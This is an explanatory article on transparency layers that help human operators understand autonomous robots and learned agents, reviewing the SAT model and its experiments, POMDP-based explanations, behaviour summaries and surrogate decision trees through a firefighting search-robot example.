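# Explaining Autonomous Robots and Agents to Their Human Teammates: Transparency Layers and How They Are Evaluated

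## What a transparency layer is and whom it serves

A transparency layer is a component that engineers add to an existing robot or software agent so that people can understand what it is doing and why. The layer does not change the robot's task. It can display text, sound an alert, project the robot's planned path onto the floor or explain its behaviour aloud. Research on these layers draws on robotics, machine learning and human factors, the study of how people work with complex machines such as aircraft. The need for them has grown as more robots learn their behaviour instead of following hand-written programs.

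A small tracked robot is searching a smoke-filled building for people. An operator outside follows it on a tablet, and a firefighter is working on the same floor. The robot reaches a junction where a short corridor leads left and a long one leads right. The operator expects it to clear the short one first, but it turns right. The operator has a few seconds to let the robot go on, steer it back or stop it, and perhaps to warn the firefighter. The operator can't tell from the turn alone whether the robot's thermal camera picked up a patch of warmth, rubble is blocking the left corridor, or training left the robot with a habit that makes no sense in this building.

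Fire brigades already have robots of roughly this kind, but a person still chooses which way to go at the junction. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes the first deployment of an exploration and extinguishing robot by the Dutch fire brigade of Limburg-Noord, at a large shop fire on 13 May 2025. Firefighters drove it by remote control. The brigade would like a more autonomous robot, because remote driving becomes hard in poor visibility and adds to an already heavy workload. Someone would then have to make sense of the turns the robot chose.

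### What the robot has learned

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary of states, actions, rewards and policies. A state is the information the robot acts on, such as its position, its battery level and what its cameras show. An action is one of the things it can do next. A policy can assign each state a single action or a probability for each possible action.

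The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the search robot's designers award 100 points for finding a person and deduct one point for every second of searching. The search ends after one corridor. The left corridor takes 10 seconds to search and has a 30% chance of holding someone, so its value is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. The right corridor takes 40 seconds and has a 70% chance, so its value is 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30, and the robot turns right.

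A learning robot does not work through that sum. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, it starts with poor estimates and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. After enough practice the estimates settle near 30 and 20, and the method outputs only those two numbers. A 40% chance of finding someone at the end of a 10-second corridor would also score 30. An operator who saw the numbers would learn that going right is better than going left, but nothing about heat or rubble.

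In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network either produces these estimates or chooses the action directly, leaving no Q-value to inspect. The network uses many numerical weights, none of which has to correspond to anything a person would call a reason. Walker's (2025) University of Washington dissertation, *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, contrasts this with a scripted robot, whose decisions trace back to lines of program logic. A learned decision may trace back only to differences between feature values that mean nothing to the user.

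Even a policy that its designers understand completely can baffle an onlooker. Walker and colleagues modelled a robot that checks the contents of eight boxes on request. It earned one reward for delivering the answer and another for looking into any box it had not yet checked, with a small penalty for every step. When the delivery reward was much larger, the robot fetched the answer at once. When the reward for new information was larger, the same method produced a robot that inspected every box while the person waited. This behaviour is optimal under the robot's reward, but it can look like a fault to an observer. Walker reports that simple explanations helped people understand such behaviour, though the researchers knew what to explain because they had written the reward themselves.

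### The people around the robot

What people need to know about a robot depends on what they have to do. *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (Scholtz, 2003) proposed the interactions and information that different human roles call for, and later work has kept most of the roles. A supervisor monitors the robot and steps in when something goes wrong, so he or she mainly needs to know whether the right turn is a sign of trouble. An operator in the narrow sense selects the robot's actions and needs to know what it perceives and which actions it can take. The firefighter on the same floor is a teammate, who works alongside the robot and mostly needs to know what it intends to do, early enough to keep out of its way or take the left corridor instead. A bystander, such as a resident on the stairs, needs to know little more than where the robot is about to go.

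Scholtz also included a role for the mechanic who works on the hardware. Walker adds "adapters", people who make lasting changes to the robot's behaviour. Their need is the most demanding because they must predict how a change will affect the robot in buildings it has not yet entered. People also change roles. In Walker's example, the owner of a home robot watches it idly, intervenes as it wanders into a forbidden room, then tries to correct its settings. Because the same person so often both supervises and steers the robot, "operator" is usually used more broadly to mean anyone who supervises, directs or can take over from it.

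All these people predict what the robot will do using a mental model, a working picture of how it behaves. The operator at the junction expected the robot to clear the nearest space first, and the right turn contradicted that model. Verhagen points out that people who get no explanation supply their own, and may credit a machine with beliefs and goals it does not have. An operator who thinks a warm patch caused the turn, when the cause was rubble, will misjudge the next junction too.

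A mental model is general knowledge of the robot, while situation awareness is an understanding of what is happening now. The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. At level 1, the operator sees that the robot has turned right; at level 2, understands that the left corridor therefore remains unsearched; and at level 3, foresees that the robot will be at the far end in 40 seconds, perhaps out of radio contact. A well-known design framework, the SAT model, sorts the contents of a robot's display by these levels.

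Endsley argues in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* that the two kinds of knowledge call for different support. Displays of what the system is doing now and will do next support situation awareness, whereas explanations mostly concern past actions and build mental models. At the junction, where time is short, a reason that would be valuable in the debriefing may come too late, or take too long to read, to help someone decide whether to stop the robot.

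That decision is a matter of reliance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) holds that people should follow an AI system's advice if and only if it is correct, and override it otherwise. Letting the robot turn right when it should not is over-reliance, and calling it back from a good choice is under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate only when the operator can tell these cases apart, so an explanation that merely raises trust in the robot would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people often fail to make the distinction and that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefit. A 2026 review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?*, reports that people still accept advice without thinking it through, and criticizes the research for neglecting realistic decisions. The junction is harder than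 the usual advice task in one respect, because the robot is already moving and an operator who hesitates has in effect accepted its choice.

### How a layer works

Walker counts a system as transparent when it provides enough information about its internal state for people to accomplish their objectives. A robot that reads out the weather forecast communicates without being transparent, because the forecast contains no information about the robot. Walker argues that the engineers who write a behaviour are currently almost solely responsible for making it transparent, and often do only part of that job. He proposes separating the creation of a behaviour from its transparent execution, and divides the work into four stages.

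Behaviour specification is ordinary robot development with existing engineering tools. For the search robot, it yields the trained policy and the software that drives the tracks. Annotation then adds meaning that the specification lacks, for instance that a certain output of the policy means "enter the right-hand corridor", or that a certain input carries thermal readings. This stage is optional, and engineers can add notes as the need arises. Configuration supplies facts and limits specific to the setting, such as that the operator is an expert, wears a headset and wants no more than one alert a minute.

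A runtime handles the last stage, execution. Walker borrows the word from programming, where it means the environment in which a program runs. The runtime carries out the specified behaviour and adds information to its output. At the junction, it would send the policy's choice to the motors as usual and also send "entering right corridor, about 40 seconds" to the tablet. If the microphone picked up too much noise for speech, the runtime could use the screen alone. In principle, one runtime could serve many robots, much as one toolkit of buttons and menus serves many computer programs. Walker describes this as a distant goal, and none of the runtimes in the dissertation covers the whole problem.

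The specification stays unchanged, but the robot's visible behaviour may change. The robot can communicate through movement. For example, it could swing its camera to the right before turning, which would take an extra second or two. One of Walker's systems gave designers a single setting for balancing expressive motion against efficient work. Walker also considers it a hazard when a robot swamps its human collaborators with status messages or distracts them with badly timed alerts. A related line of research studies the design of this human-facing part as a separate subject. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) distinguishes the interface from the explanation it presents and from the explainability of the underlying model.

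How much a layer can offer depends on the behaviour beneath it. Verhagen distinguishes transparency, which is disclosing information, from explainability, which is clarifying it. A robot that reports "Entering right corridor" discloses what it is doing, and adding "because the thermal camera shows a warm patch" clarifies it. Walker's layers may do either. Almost any policy permits disclosure, since the layer need only read the policy's output. Clarification requires access to whatever produced the choice, and Walker states that any automatic layer can do less as a behaviour contains more black boxes and they play a larger role in it.

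The dissertation's own results partly support this. Walker and colleagues built tools that help people review robot failures, including one that describes them in plain language. The tools could handle opaque components by using recorded data. But the behaviours were finite state machines, in which engineers had already divided the task into distinct stages with rules for moving between them. A network that turns camera images directly into track speeds has no such stages to report.

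Clear names for a robot's actions may not explain why it takes them. Walker describes an operator who watches a robot prod an object in a crowded bin and cannot tell whether it is failing to grasp the object or pushing it out of the way. Naming the current action only partly resolves this, because the reason lies in the robot's larger plan. Similarly, an operator who reads "entering right corridor" still does not know whether the robot will come back for the left one.

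### Where the reasons come from

To explain a robot's actions, engineers can leave the trained network as it is and generate an explanation afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Or they can train an interpretable policy, which a person can read directly, such as a set of rules or a small decision tree. With one such tree, the search robot might turn right if the right side is warmer than the left, and otherwise take the shorter corridor. The operator can see the reason for the robot's choice by looking at the branch it followed. Strictly speaking, an interpretable policy is not a layer, because it replaces the opaque policy, and its designers must show that such a simple policy can still search a building well.

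The post-hoc route keeps the network and its skill, but Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) observed in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that a post-hoc explanation need not follow the reasoning that led to the action. A message about a warm patch may satisfy the operator even if the network responded to the width of the corridor. Such a message is plausible but not faithful, and detecting this requires separate tests on the policy.

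Some methods fall between the two routes. They train a readable surrogate, such as a decision tree, to imitate the network, while the network continues to control the robot. Saulières classifies surrogates as interpretable policies and counts 34 works that use them, compared with 54 that learn a readable policy directly. The difference is considerable for the operator, because a surrogate explains the robot only to the extent that it imitates the network accurately.

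The survey covers more than 250 papers from 2024 or earlier and classifies them by what each method explains and how. A method may explain a single action, a sequence of actions, or the policy as a whole.

| What the method explains | An operator's question | Main ways of answering | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Why right, here and now? | Features of the state that mattered; outcomes expected from the action | 90 |
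| A sequence of actions | Why has it spent ten minutes in this wing? | Comparison with an alternative sequence; the steps that mattered most | 13 |
| The whole policy | How does it choose at junctions? | Readable policies; summaries of behaviour; readable models of the task; visual analysis | 176 |

Other authors call explanations of a single decision local and those of a whole policy global. Local explanations suit an operator who must act now, while global ones suit training before the mission, when there is time to build a mental model. The neglect of sequences is a problem for robotics because a supervisor who has been watching another screen will often ask about the last ten minutes, not the last turn. Saulières attributes this neglect to the influence of earlier work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, where there is only one decision or the whole model to explain.

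Researchers disagree about what the operator at the junction should get. Some would display the robot's goals, reasons and forecasts as it moves. Others describe the learned policy as a whole, identify what drove a single decision, or replace the opaque network with a policy that people can read. Another group focuses on the difference between what the robot does and the operator's expectation that the short corridor comes first. Language models can now turn an account of the robot's behaviour into fluent speech. There is also a case for giving the operator only good evidence of how often the robot is right in places like this one, without any reasons.

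These views differ on what counts as success. Walker warns that how well people think they understand a robot can differ from how well they actually do. Of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely in the field, only 55 include a user study of their method. The views also differ on whether an explanation must be true of the policy or merely useful, whether teams perform better with explanations than without them, and whether results from volunteers at a screen apply to a fire crew working with a real robot in smoke.

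## Showing operators the robot's goals, reasons and forecasts

Human-factors researchers start from the operator's decision. The information the operator at the junction needs depends on the building, the mission and the few seconds available, not on whether a neural network or ten lines of program logic made the robot turn right. A complete account of the network would be useless there, but a goal, a reason and an arrival time on the tablet might be enough if they appear before the robot is too far down the corridor to call back.

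Jessie Chen's group at the US Army Research Laboratory turned this view into a guide for designers, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) treats transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The agent may be a robot or software that plans for several robots.

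Chen and colleagues want operators to use the agent correctly, so they state that a transparent display should lower trust in an unreliable agent. Besides over-reliance and under-reliance, they list a case that simpler schemes leave out, in which the operator rightly overrides the robot but then makes the wrong correction.

### The three levels

The SAT model sorts what a display can show into three levels, which match Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection.

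| SAT level | What the display shows | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and proposed action | "Searching for people. Turning into right corridor." |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Warm patch on the right, none on the left. Left corridor is open and comes next." |
| 3 | Predicted outcome, its likelihood and the uncertainty | "Far end in 40 seconds. 70% chance of finding someone. Radio may drop out. Smoke makes the heat reading uncertain." |

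Level 2 gives the robot's reason for turning, which an operator can't tell from the turn alone. Level 3 may still change the decision, since an operator who accepts the reason might not accept the predicted loss of radio contact.

The SAT levels are separate kinds of information, and a display can leave one out, whereas in Endsley's theory each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, such as "Turning right, far end in 40 seconds, radio may drop out." This is sensible for the junction, but nobody had tested it when Bhaskara reviewed the early experiments three years later in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (2017).

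Much of the 2014 report is about how to display this information so that people can understand it quickly. On a map of several vehicles, for instance, an icon's size can show how soon the vehicle could arrive, and its opacity can show how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. The operator can then quickly see why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle. Uncertainty is harder to display. For example, a rise in the probability of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues advise designers to consider ranges and graphics instead of bare probabilities, and to train operators to read them.

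### Tests with unmanned vehicles and a robotic mule

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels on a planning task. Participants directed a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered a preferred plan A and a backup plan B, and the participant chose between them. Plan A was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information the participant had to consider, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

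Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed or sensor coverage, in text and in a graphic with wedges of different sizes. The fullest also showed projections and what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara's review gives the rates of correct acceptance and rejection. The last column below combines them, weighted for five sound recommendations to every three faulty ones.

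| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and projections | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the plans did little better than someone who always accepted plan A, which would have been right in 63% of missions. The reasons helped with both sound and faulty recommendations. The projections helped almost only with faulty ones, probably because an agent that reports a gap in its knowledge prompts people to check what they know themselves. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

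Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a revised display that separated uncertainty from the other projections. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, report that people again performed best with everything on the screen, but took significantly longer to decide. A few extra seconds matter little when someone is choosing a mission plan, but they would matter more at the junction, where the robot would keep moving while the operator decided.

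The Autonomous Squad Member is closer to the search robot. It is a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad and chooses its own actions, such as taking cover or going around an obstacle. Its display uses icons, one of which shows the factor that most influenced its choice, such as time or resources. Red blocks show its predicted resource use, and half-transparent blocks mark uncertainty. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot on four versions of the display. The experimenters paused the simulation at obstacles and asked participants about the robot's status, its reasons and what would happen next.

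Answers about the robot's current status did not differ between displays. People understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state better when the display showed both reasons and forecasts than when it showed reasons without forecasts. Adding uncertainty did not improve scores further. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% or 7% of the variation in scores. The icon for the robot's main reason did not by itself help people understand its reasons, perhaps because an icon that stands for "resources" means little until the viewer can see how much the robot expects to use.

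Participants also reported the most trust in the mule when they saw forecasts. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that people who received more information trusted a robot more, and concluded that such displays calibrate trust effectively. Higher trust alone can't establish that the displays calibrate trust, because by the standard Chen and colleagues set in 2014, the right amount of trust depends on how reliable the robot is.

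### When more reasons did not help

RoboLeader is a software agent that manages a group of robots for a person. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people guide a convoy of one manned and two unmanned vehicles through a simulated town. In each of three missions, RoboLeader recommended six route changes, two of which were wrong. Attentive participants could spot the errors from messages in which the commander confirmed a reported hazard or announced that it had cleared. Participants also had to scan camera feeds for threats and answer questions, which divided their attention.

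The experimenters divided the participants into groups of 20. Participants who saw only the recommendations accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. Those who also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, accepted 1.14. Those who saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it accepted 2.65.

Wright and colleagues had predicted this kind of reversal, and they attribute it partly to information overload. One extra number seems too little to overload anyone, and it did not raise the participants' workload ratings. Their other explanation, ambiguity, is more convincing, because someone who learns that a report of fog is four hours old still doesn't know whether the fog has lifted.

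This experiment suggests that trust ratings are a poor basis for choosing a display. The group that saw the reason without its age made the fewest mistakes but reported the least trust in RoboLeader, while the group that also saw the age reported the most trust.

In a second experiment, where participants had information about both the original and alternative routes, RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad advice. Differences between individuals mattered more. Among people who saw reasons, those who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation did better than those who scored high. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues conclude that the reasons seemed to hurt the more complacent participants more than they helped anyone.

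Adding forecasts can also worsen performance. Bhaskara describes a route-planning experiment in which people who saw predicted resource use burned more fuel than people who saw only the agent's reasons, though less than people who saw neither. She also points out that experimenters put different information in the upper transparency levels: predicted outcomes in one study, uncertainty in another, and the age of a report in the RoboLeader study. Because "more transparency" meant something different in each study, it is hard to tell a designer what to add.

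### Letting the operator answer

In response to these mixed results, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended the model so that the person and the robot both share their goals, reasoning and projections, and tell each other who is doing which part of the task. For example, an agent might report that its plan respects three constraints, when the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. The operator can then tell the agent to ignore that constraint and plan again. At the junction, the operator could reply that the warm patch is a radiator, and the robot would turn back to the short corridor.

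The extended model also describes how the levels affect one another. A new goal changes which constraints are relevant, and the new constraints change the forecast. When events contradict the forecast, the robot has to revise its reasoning or its goal. A display that shows an outdated reason beside the current plan would mislead operators, so it has to update all three levels together.

As a first step, the mule's display showed how the robot interpreted what its human teammates were doing, so they could notice a misunderstanding. Controls for correcting the robot's priorities were only planned in 2018, so the experiments above did not test whether they help. Such controls also go beyond a transparency layer, strictly defined, because the operator can use them to change the robot's goals. They also require software that can use the correction. A planner with an explicit list of constraints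 can drop one, but a network trained on camera images may have no input through which an operator could tell it that an object is a radiator.

### Generating the messages from a model

A robot in the field can't rely on someone to write its messages for each new situation. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) generated them automatically from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a decision-maker that can't observe the whole situation directly and so acts on probabilities. Each of the model's six parts can supply a message. Their simulated robot scouts buildings in a town ahead of a human teammate.

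| Part of the POMDP | For the scouting robot | Content of a message |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | Where the team is, and whether a building holds gunmen or chemicals | 67% confidence that the building is safe |
| Actions, A | Move to a location; declare a building safe or dangerous | The doctor's office is safe |
| Transition probabilities, P | The likely effect of each action, including harm to the teammate | A 33% risk of injury without protective gear |
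| Observations, Ω | Readings from the chemical sensor, camera and microphone | Traces of chemicals detected |
| Observation probabilities, O | How often each sensor misses a threat or gives a false alarm | The camera misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Rewards, R | The value of finishing the search, the teammate's health and time | Protective gear will slow the teammate a little |

Because the robot can't see the true state, it keeps a belief b(s), the probability it assigns to each state s. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates that belief:

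b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state s′ after the action. The factor in front gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and ∝ means that the robot then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief that gunmen are in a café. Its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time, never raises a false alarm, and now shows nobody. Scanning the café doesn't change who is inside, so the robot updates its belief from the camera reading alone. "Gunmen" gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and "no gunmen" gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the belief in gunmen falls to 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7%. If an injury would delay the team by 600 seconds and protective gear would delay it by 60, going in without gear has an expected delay of about 42 seconds. That is less than the 60 seconds for gear, so the robot declares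 the café safe. Software can insert any of these numbers into a prewritten sentence.

Wang and colleagues ran an online experiment in which a robot told people whether buildings were safe. The robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence percentage, or with its sensor readings. The analysis covered 140 people, who each carried out three missions with eight buildings and decided at every door whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Some participants had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes called a building safe when there were gunmen inside.

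With the faulty robot, people who received only verdicts made the right decision 71.9% of the time and completed 52.2% of their missions. Confidence percentages raised these figures to 91.9% and 97.1%, and sensor readings raised them to 87.0% and 93.7%. The robot was wrong 16.7% of the time, so a person who always obeyed it would have been right about 83% of the time. Only the groups given these explanations beat that rate, which required them to reject some of its wrong verdicts. With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference.

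Trust in the faulty robot's ability rose from 4.31 on a seven-point scale to just over 6 when it explained itself, nearly as high as trust in the faultless robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted it more because the explanations made it more useful. That is plausible, but participants' decisions are better evidence than their ratings. Participants who saw only confidence percentages also felt they understood how the robot decided, although a percentage doesn't show how the robot works and wouldn't help anyone find the broken camera.

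The percentages were useful because the robot's other sensors still worked. When the microphone picked up hostile voices and the camera showed nobody, the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in its conclusion. A robot that had no second source of evidence, or that gave too much weight to its camera data, could have reported high confidence in a wrong answer.

### What to show and how to obtain it

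The messages of Wang and colleagues depend on a hand-written model whose states already have names, such as "gunmen in the café". A network trained by reinforcement learning has no such labelled parts. The weakness of the human-factors view is that the SAT model specifies what to show an operator but not how to extract it from a learned policy.

The early experiments largely avoided the problem of discovering an agent's reasons, because designers wrote both the reasons and the behaviour. In the unmanned-vehicle studies, the planner was a simulated agent that researchers could quickly reconfigure to show different levels of information. Bhaskara notes that in Mercado's study the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The mule's design was more ambitious, since its planning software was to pass goals, actions and events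 to the display, but that software also represented its goals explicitly.

For a search robot with a learned policy, engineers can mostly provide level 1 (goals). They can also approximate parts of level 3 (forecasts) by running the policy forward in a simulator, as long as the simulator resembles the building. Level 2 (reasons) is the hardest to provide. If a designer fills it in with a sensible guess, the display will fit the SAT model but may not reflect how the policy works.

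Defenders of the model can reply that it is meant to give engineers a requirement, not a way to extract explanations. Engineers can judge any technique for explaining a network by whether it tells operators what they need to know in time to act. The National Academies committee goes further and expects learned systems to make real-time displays more necessary. A system that keeps learning may no longer match the mental model its operator formed in training, so the operator has to rely more on the current display.

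The committee also reports an opposing view, that people under pressure have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, and that transparency therefore belongs in training, briefings and debriefings. It lists methods suited to learned systems among open research needs. Someone has to find out what a policy has learned before its reasons can be explained to the operator, whether during the task or beforehand.

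## Describing a whole learned policy after training

Engineers can describe a whole policy post hoc by running it many times, usually in a simulator, and summarizing how it behaves. The crew then studies the summary before a mission. An operator who knows that the robot heads for warmth won't be surprised when it turns right at the junction, and may not need a message about it.

### Answering questions from a record of behaviour

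*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers a co-worker's questions about a robot with natural-language sentences. The system works from the controller's observed behaviour, so it can explain controllers that use hand-written conditional logic, tables of Q-values or deep networks.

The software first records each state the controller encounters and the action that followed. A raw state is a list of numbers, such as temperatures and distances, so the software labels it with predicates, which are small yes-or-no tests with names people understand, such as "the right side is warmer".

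Suppose the search robot's record covers several thousand junctions, and the engineers supply three predicates, each either true or false at a given junction. These predicates sort the junctions into eight groups, and within each group the robot always turned the same way.

| Right side warmer | Left corridor blocked | Thick smoke | Robot turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Right |
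| Yes | Yes | No | Right |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| No | Yes | No | Right |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right |
| No | No | No | Left |
| No | No | Yes | Left |

When the operator asks "When do you turn right?", the software picks out the six matching rows. Listing them would give a correct answer with 18 conditions, so the software shortens it with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies logical formulas. The algorithm merges two rows that differ in only one label by dropping that label, since the robot turned right either way. The top two rows differ only in smoke, so they merge into "right side warmer, left corridor open". The next two merge into "right side warmer, left corridor blocked". These two results differ only in the blockage, so they merge into "right side warmer". The four rows with a blocked left corridor shrink to "left corridor blocked" in the same way. The final formula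 is "right side warmer or left corridor blocked", which a template turns into a sentence.

Other questions use the same record.

| Question | What the software looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When do you turn right? | The labels of states in which the robot turned right | "I turn right when the right side is warmer or the left corridor is blocked." |
| What will you do when the left corridor is blocked? | The actions recorded in states with that label | "I will turn right." |
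| Why did you not turn left? | The difference between the current labels and those of states in which the robot turned left | "Because the right side is warmer. I turn left when it is not warmer and the left corridor is open." |

Hayes and Shah present these answers partly as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults. If the robot had answered that it turns right when the smoke is thick, a firefighter with no knowledge of neural networks could tell that something was wrong.

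The record does not fully support the "because" in the last answer. If warm corridors also tend to be wide, the network may be responding to the width. The answer could then predict the robot's behaviour well in familiar buildings but give the wrong reason for it.

### Who supplies the predicates

The software can describe the robot only in terms that somebody has given it. If the engineers had left out the heat predicate, the table would have only four groups, and the robot would have turned right at least some of the time in each. The algorithm would then cancel every label, leaving the operator with "I turn right at any time."

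The same thing happens with real policies. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to networks trained on standard control problems, using predicates that split each measurement into high and low. The method produced no explanation for a network that balances a pole on a cart, or for one that drives an underpowered car up a hill, because every combination of labels occurred with one or more of the actions.

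Where the method did produce explanations, Terra and colleagues turned them into rules and counted how often the rules gave the same action as the network. The rules matched 72.0% of the actions of a network that tilts mobile-phone antennas. They matched only 42.8% of the actions of a network that lands a simulated spacecraft, so a crew member who used them to predict the spacecraft's actions would be wrong more than half the time.

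Better predicates make these explanations more accurate. Terra and colleagues replaced the logical simplification with a method that groups similar states, and automatically set the cut-off between high and low at the point that best separates the network's actions. For the hill-climbing car, agreement rose from 68.3% with a cut-off at the median to 81.8% with the automatic one. But a cut-off chosen this way may not mean anything to the user. In their antenna example, an expert calls a signal strong above 13 decibels, while the recorded actions might separate best at 10. Similarly, a firefighter told that a corridor is "hot" would need to know the temperature at which the software applies that label.

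Finer labels also make explanations longer. When Terra and colleagues split each measurement into five levels instead of two, average agreement rose from 74.7% to 80.2%, while the average explanation grew from about 15 conditions to 20. The original method also scales poorly because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of predicates. Three predicates give eight combinations, and 20 give more than a million.

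For a robot that sees through cameras, even a simple predicate such as "a person is visible" requires a separate detector. If the detector mistakes a coat for a person, the explanation will be wrong even if the rest of the software works well.

### Showing the decisions that matter

A policy summary shows people short recordings of the robot at work, so it doesn't need predicates. Choosing the recordings is difficult because a search robot spends most of its time driving along corridors, and a crew would learn very little from watching an hour of that.

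Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments when the choice of action makes a large difference. Their algorithm gives each state s an importance score, the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose that at a junction the search robot values turning right at 3 and turning left at 1, so the junction's importance is 3 − 1 = 2. Further along the corridor, it values keeping to the middle at 3.0 and keeping to the wall at 2.9, so the importance there is only 0.1, and the crew would see the junction instead.

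HIGHLIGHTS runs the policy in simulation and keeps the most important states, replacing the least important one whenever it finds a more important one. Each clip includes the steps just before and after the state, because a viewer can learn very little from a single frame. In the experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 steps each. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids nearly identical clips by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replacing that one only if the new state is more important.

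Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man programs that differed in skill because they had received different amounts of training. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two programs at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips misled people when the best program was compared with the worst, apparently because the best program took more risks early on.

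A second experiment with 48 people again found an advantage over random clips. For the two players closest in skill, the odds of a correct choice were also 4.2 times as high with varied clips as with the basic algorithm. People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In one comparison, HIGHLIGHTS made participants significantly more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people can't judge whether a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits.

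The participants' task resembles that of a fire brigade choosing between two trained policies to install. The operator at the junction has the harder task of predicting what a single policy will do next. The clips also don't show the robot's reasons. To show these, engineers would need another technique, such as reward decomposition, which splits an action's value into parts like finding people and saving time.

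Viewers therefore have to interpret the clips themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with summaries that a language model wrote from logs of the agent's behaviour. Of the 192 people in the analysis, 75.5% preferred the text, but they were not significantly better at recognizing the agent from the text than from the clips.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that the importance score is sensitive to which actions are available. If the search robot could also drive down a stairwell at any point, an action worth −50, the junction and the corridor would both score 53 and the algorithm could not distinguish them. They also acknowledge that the score relies on the robot's own estimates. If the robot has wrongly learned that a weakened floor is as good a route as a sound one, it gives both routes the same value. The importance is then zero, and the summary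 omits a mistake that the crew needs to see.

### Fitting a readable copy to the network

People can read a surrogate, such as a decision tree fitted to the network's choices, instead of watching the robot act. The network still controls the robot, so it matters how closely the surrogate matches it. Researchers usually measure this fidelity as the percentage of states in which the two choose the same action.

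The simplest procedure is to record the network's choices and fit a decision tree to them. This data covers only the states that the network visits, so one wrong action may take the tree to a state unlike any in its training data. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore let the tree control the simulated agent, record the action the network would choose in each state the tree reaches, add those actions to the data and fit a new tree. After several rounds, they keep the best tree. Their trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played the video game Pong perfectly, although they received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image.

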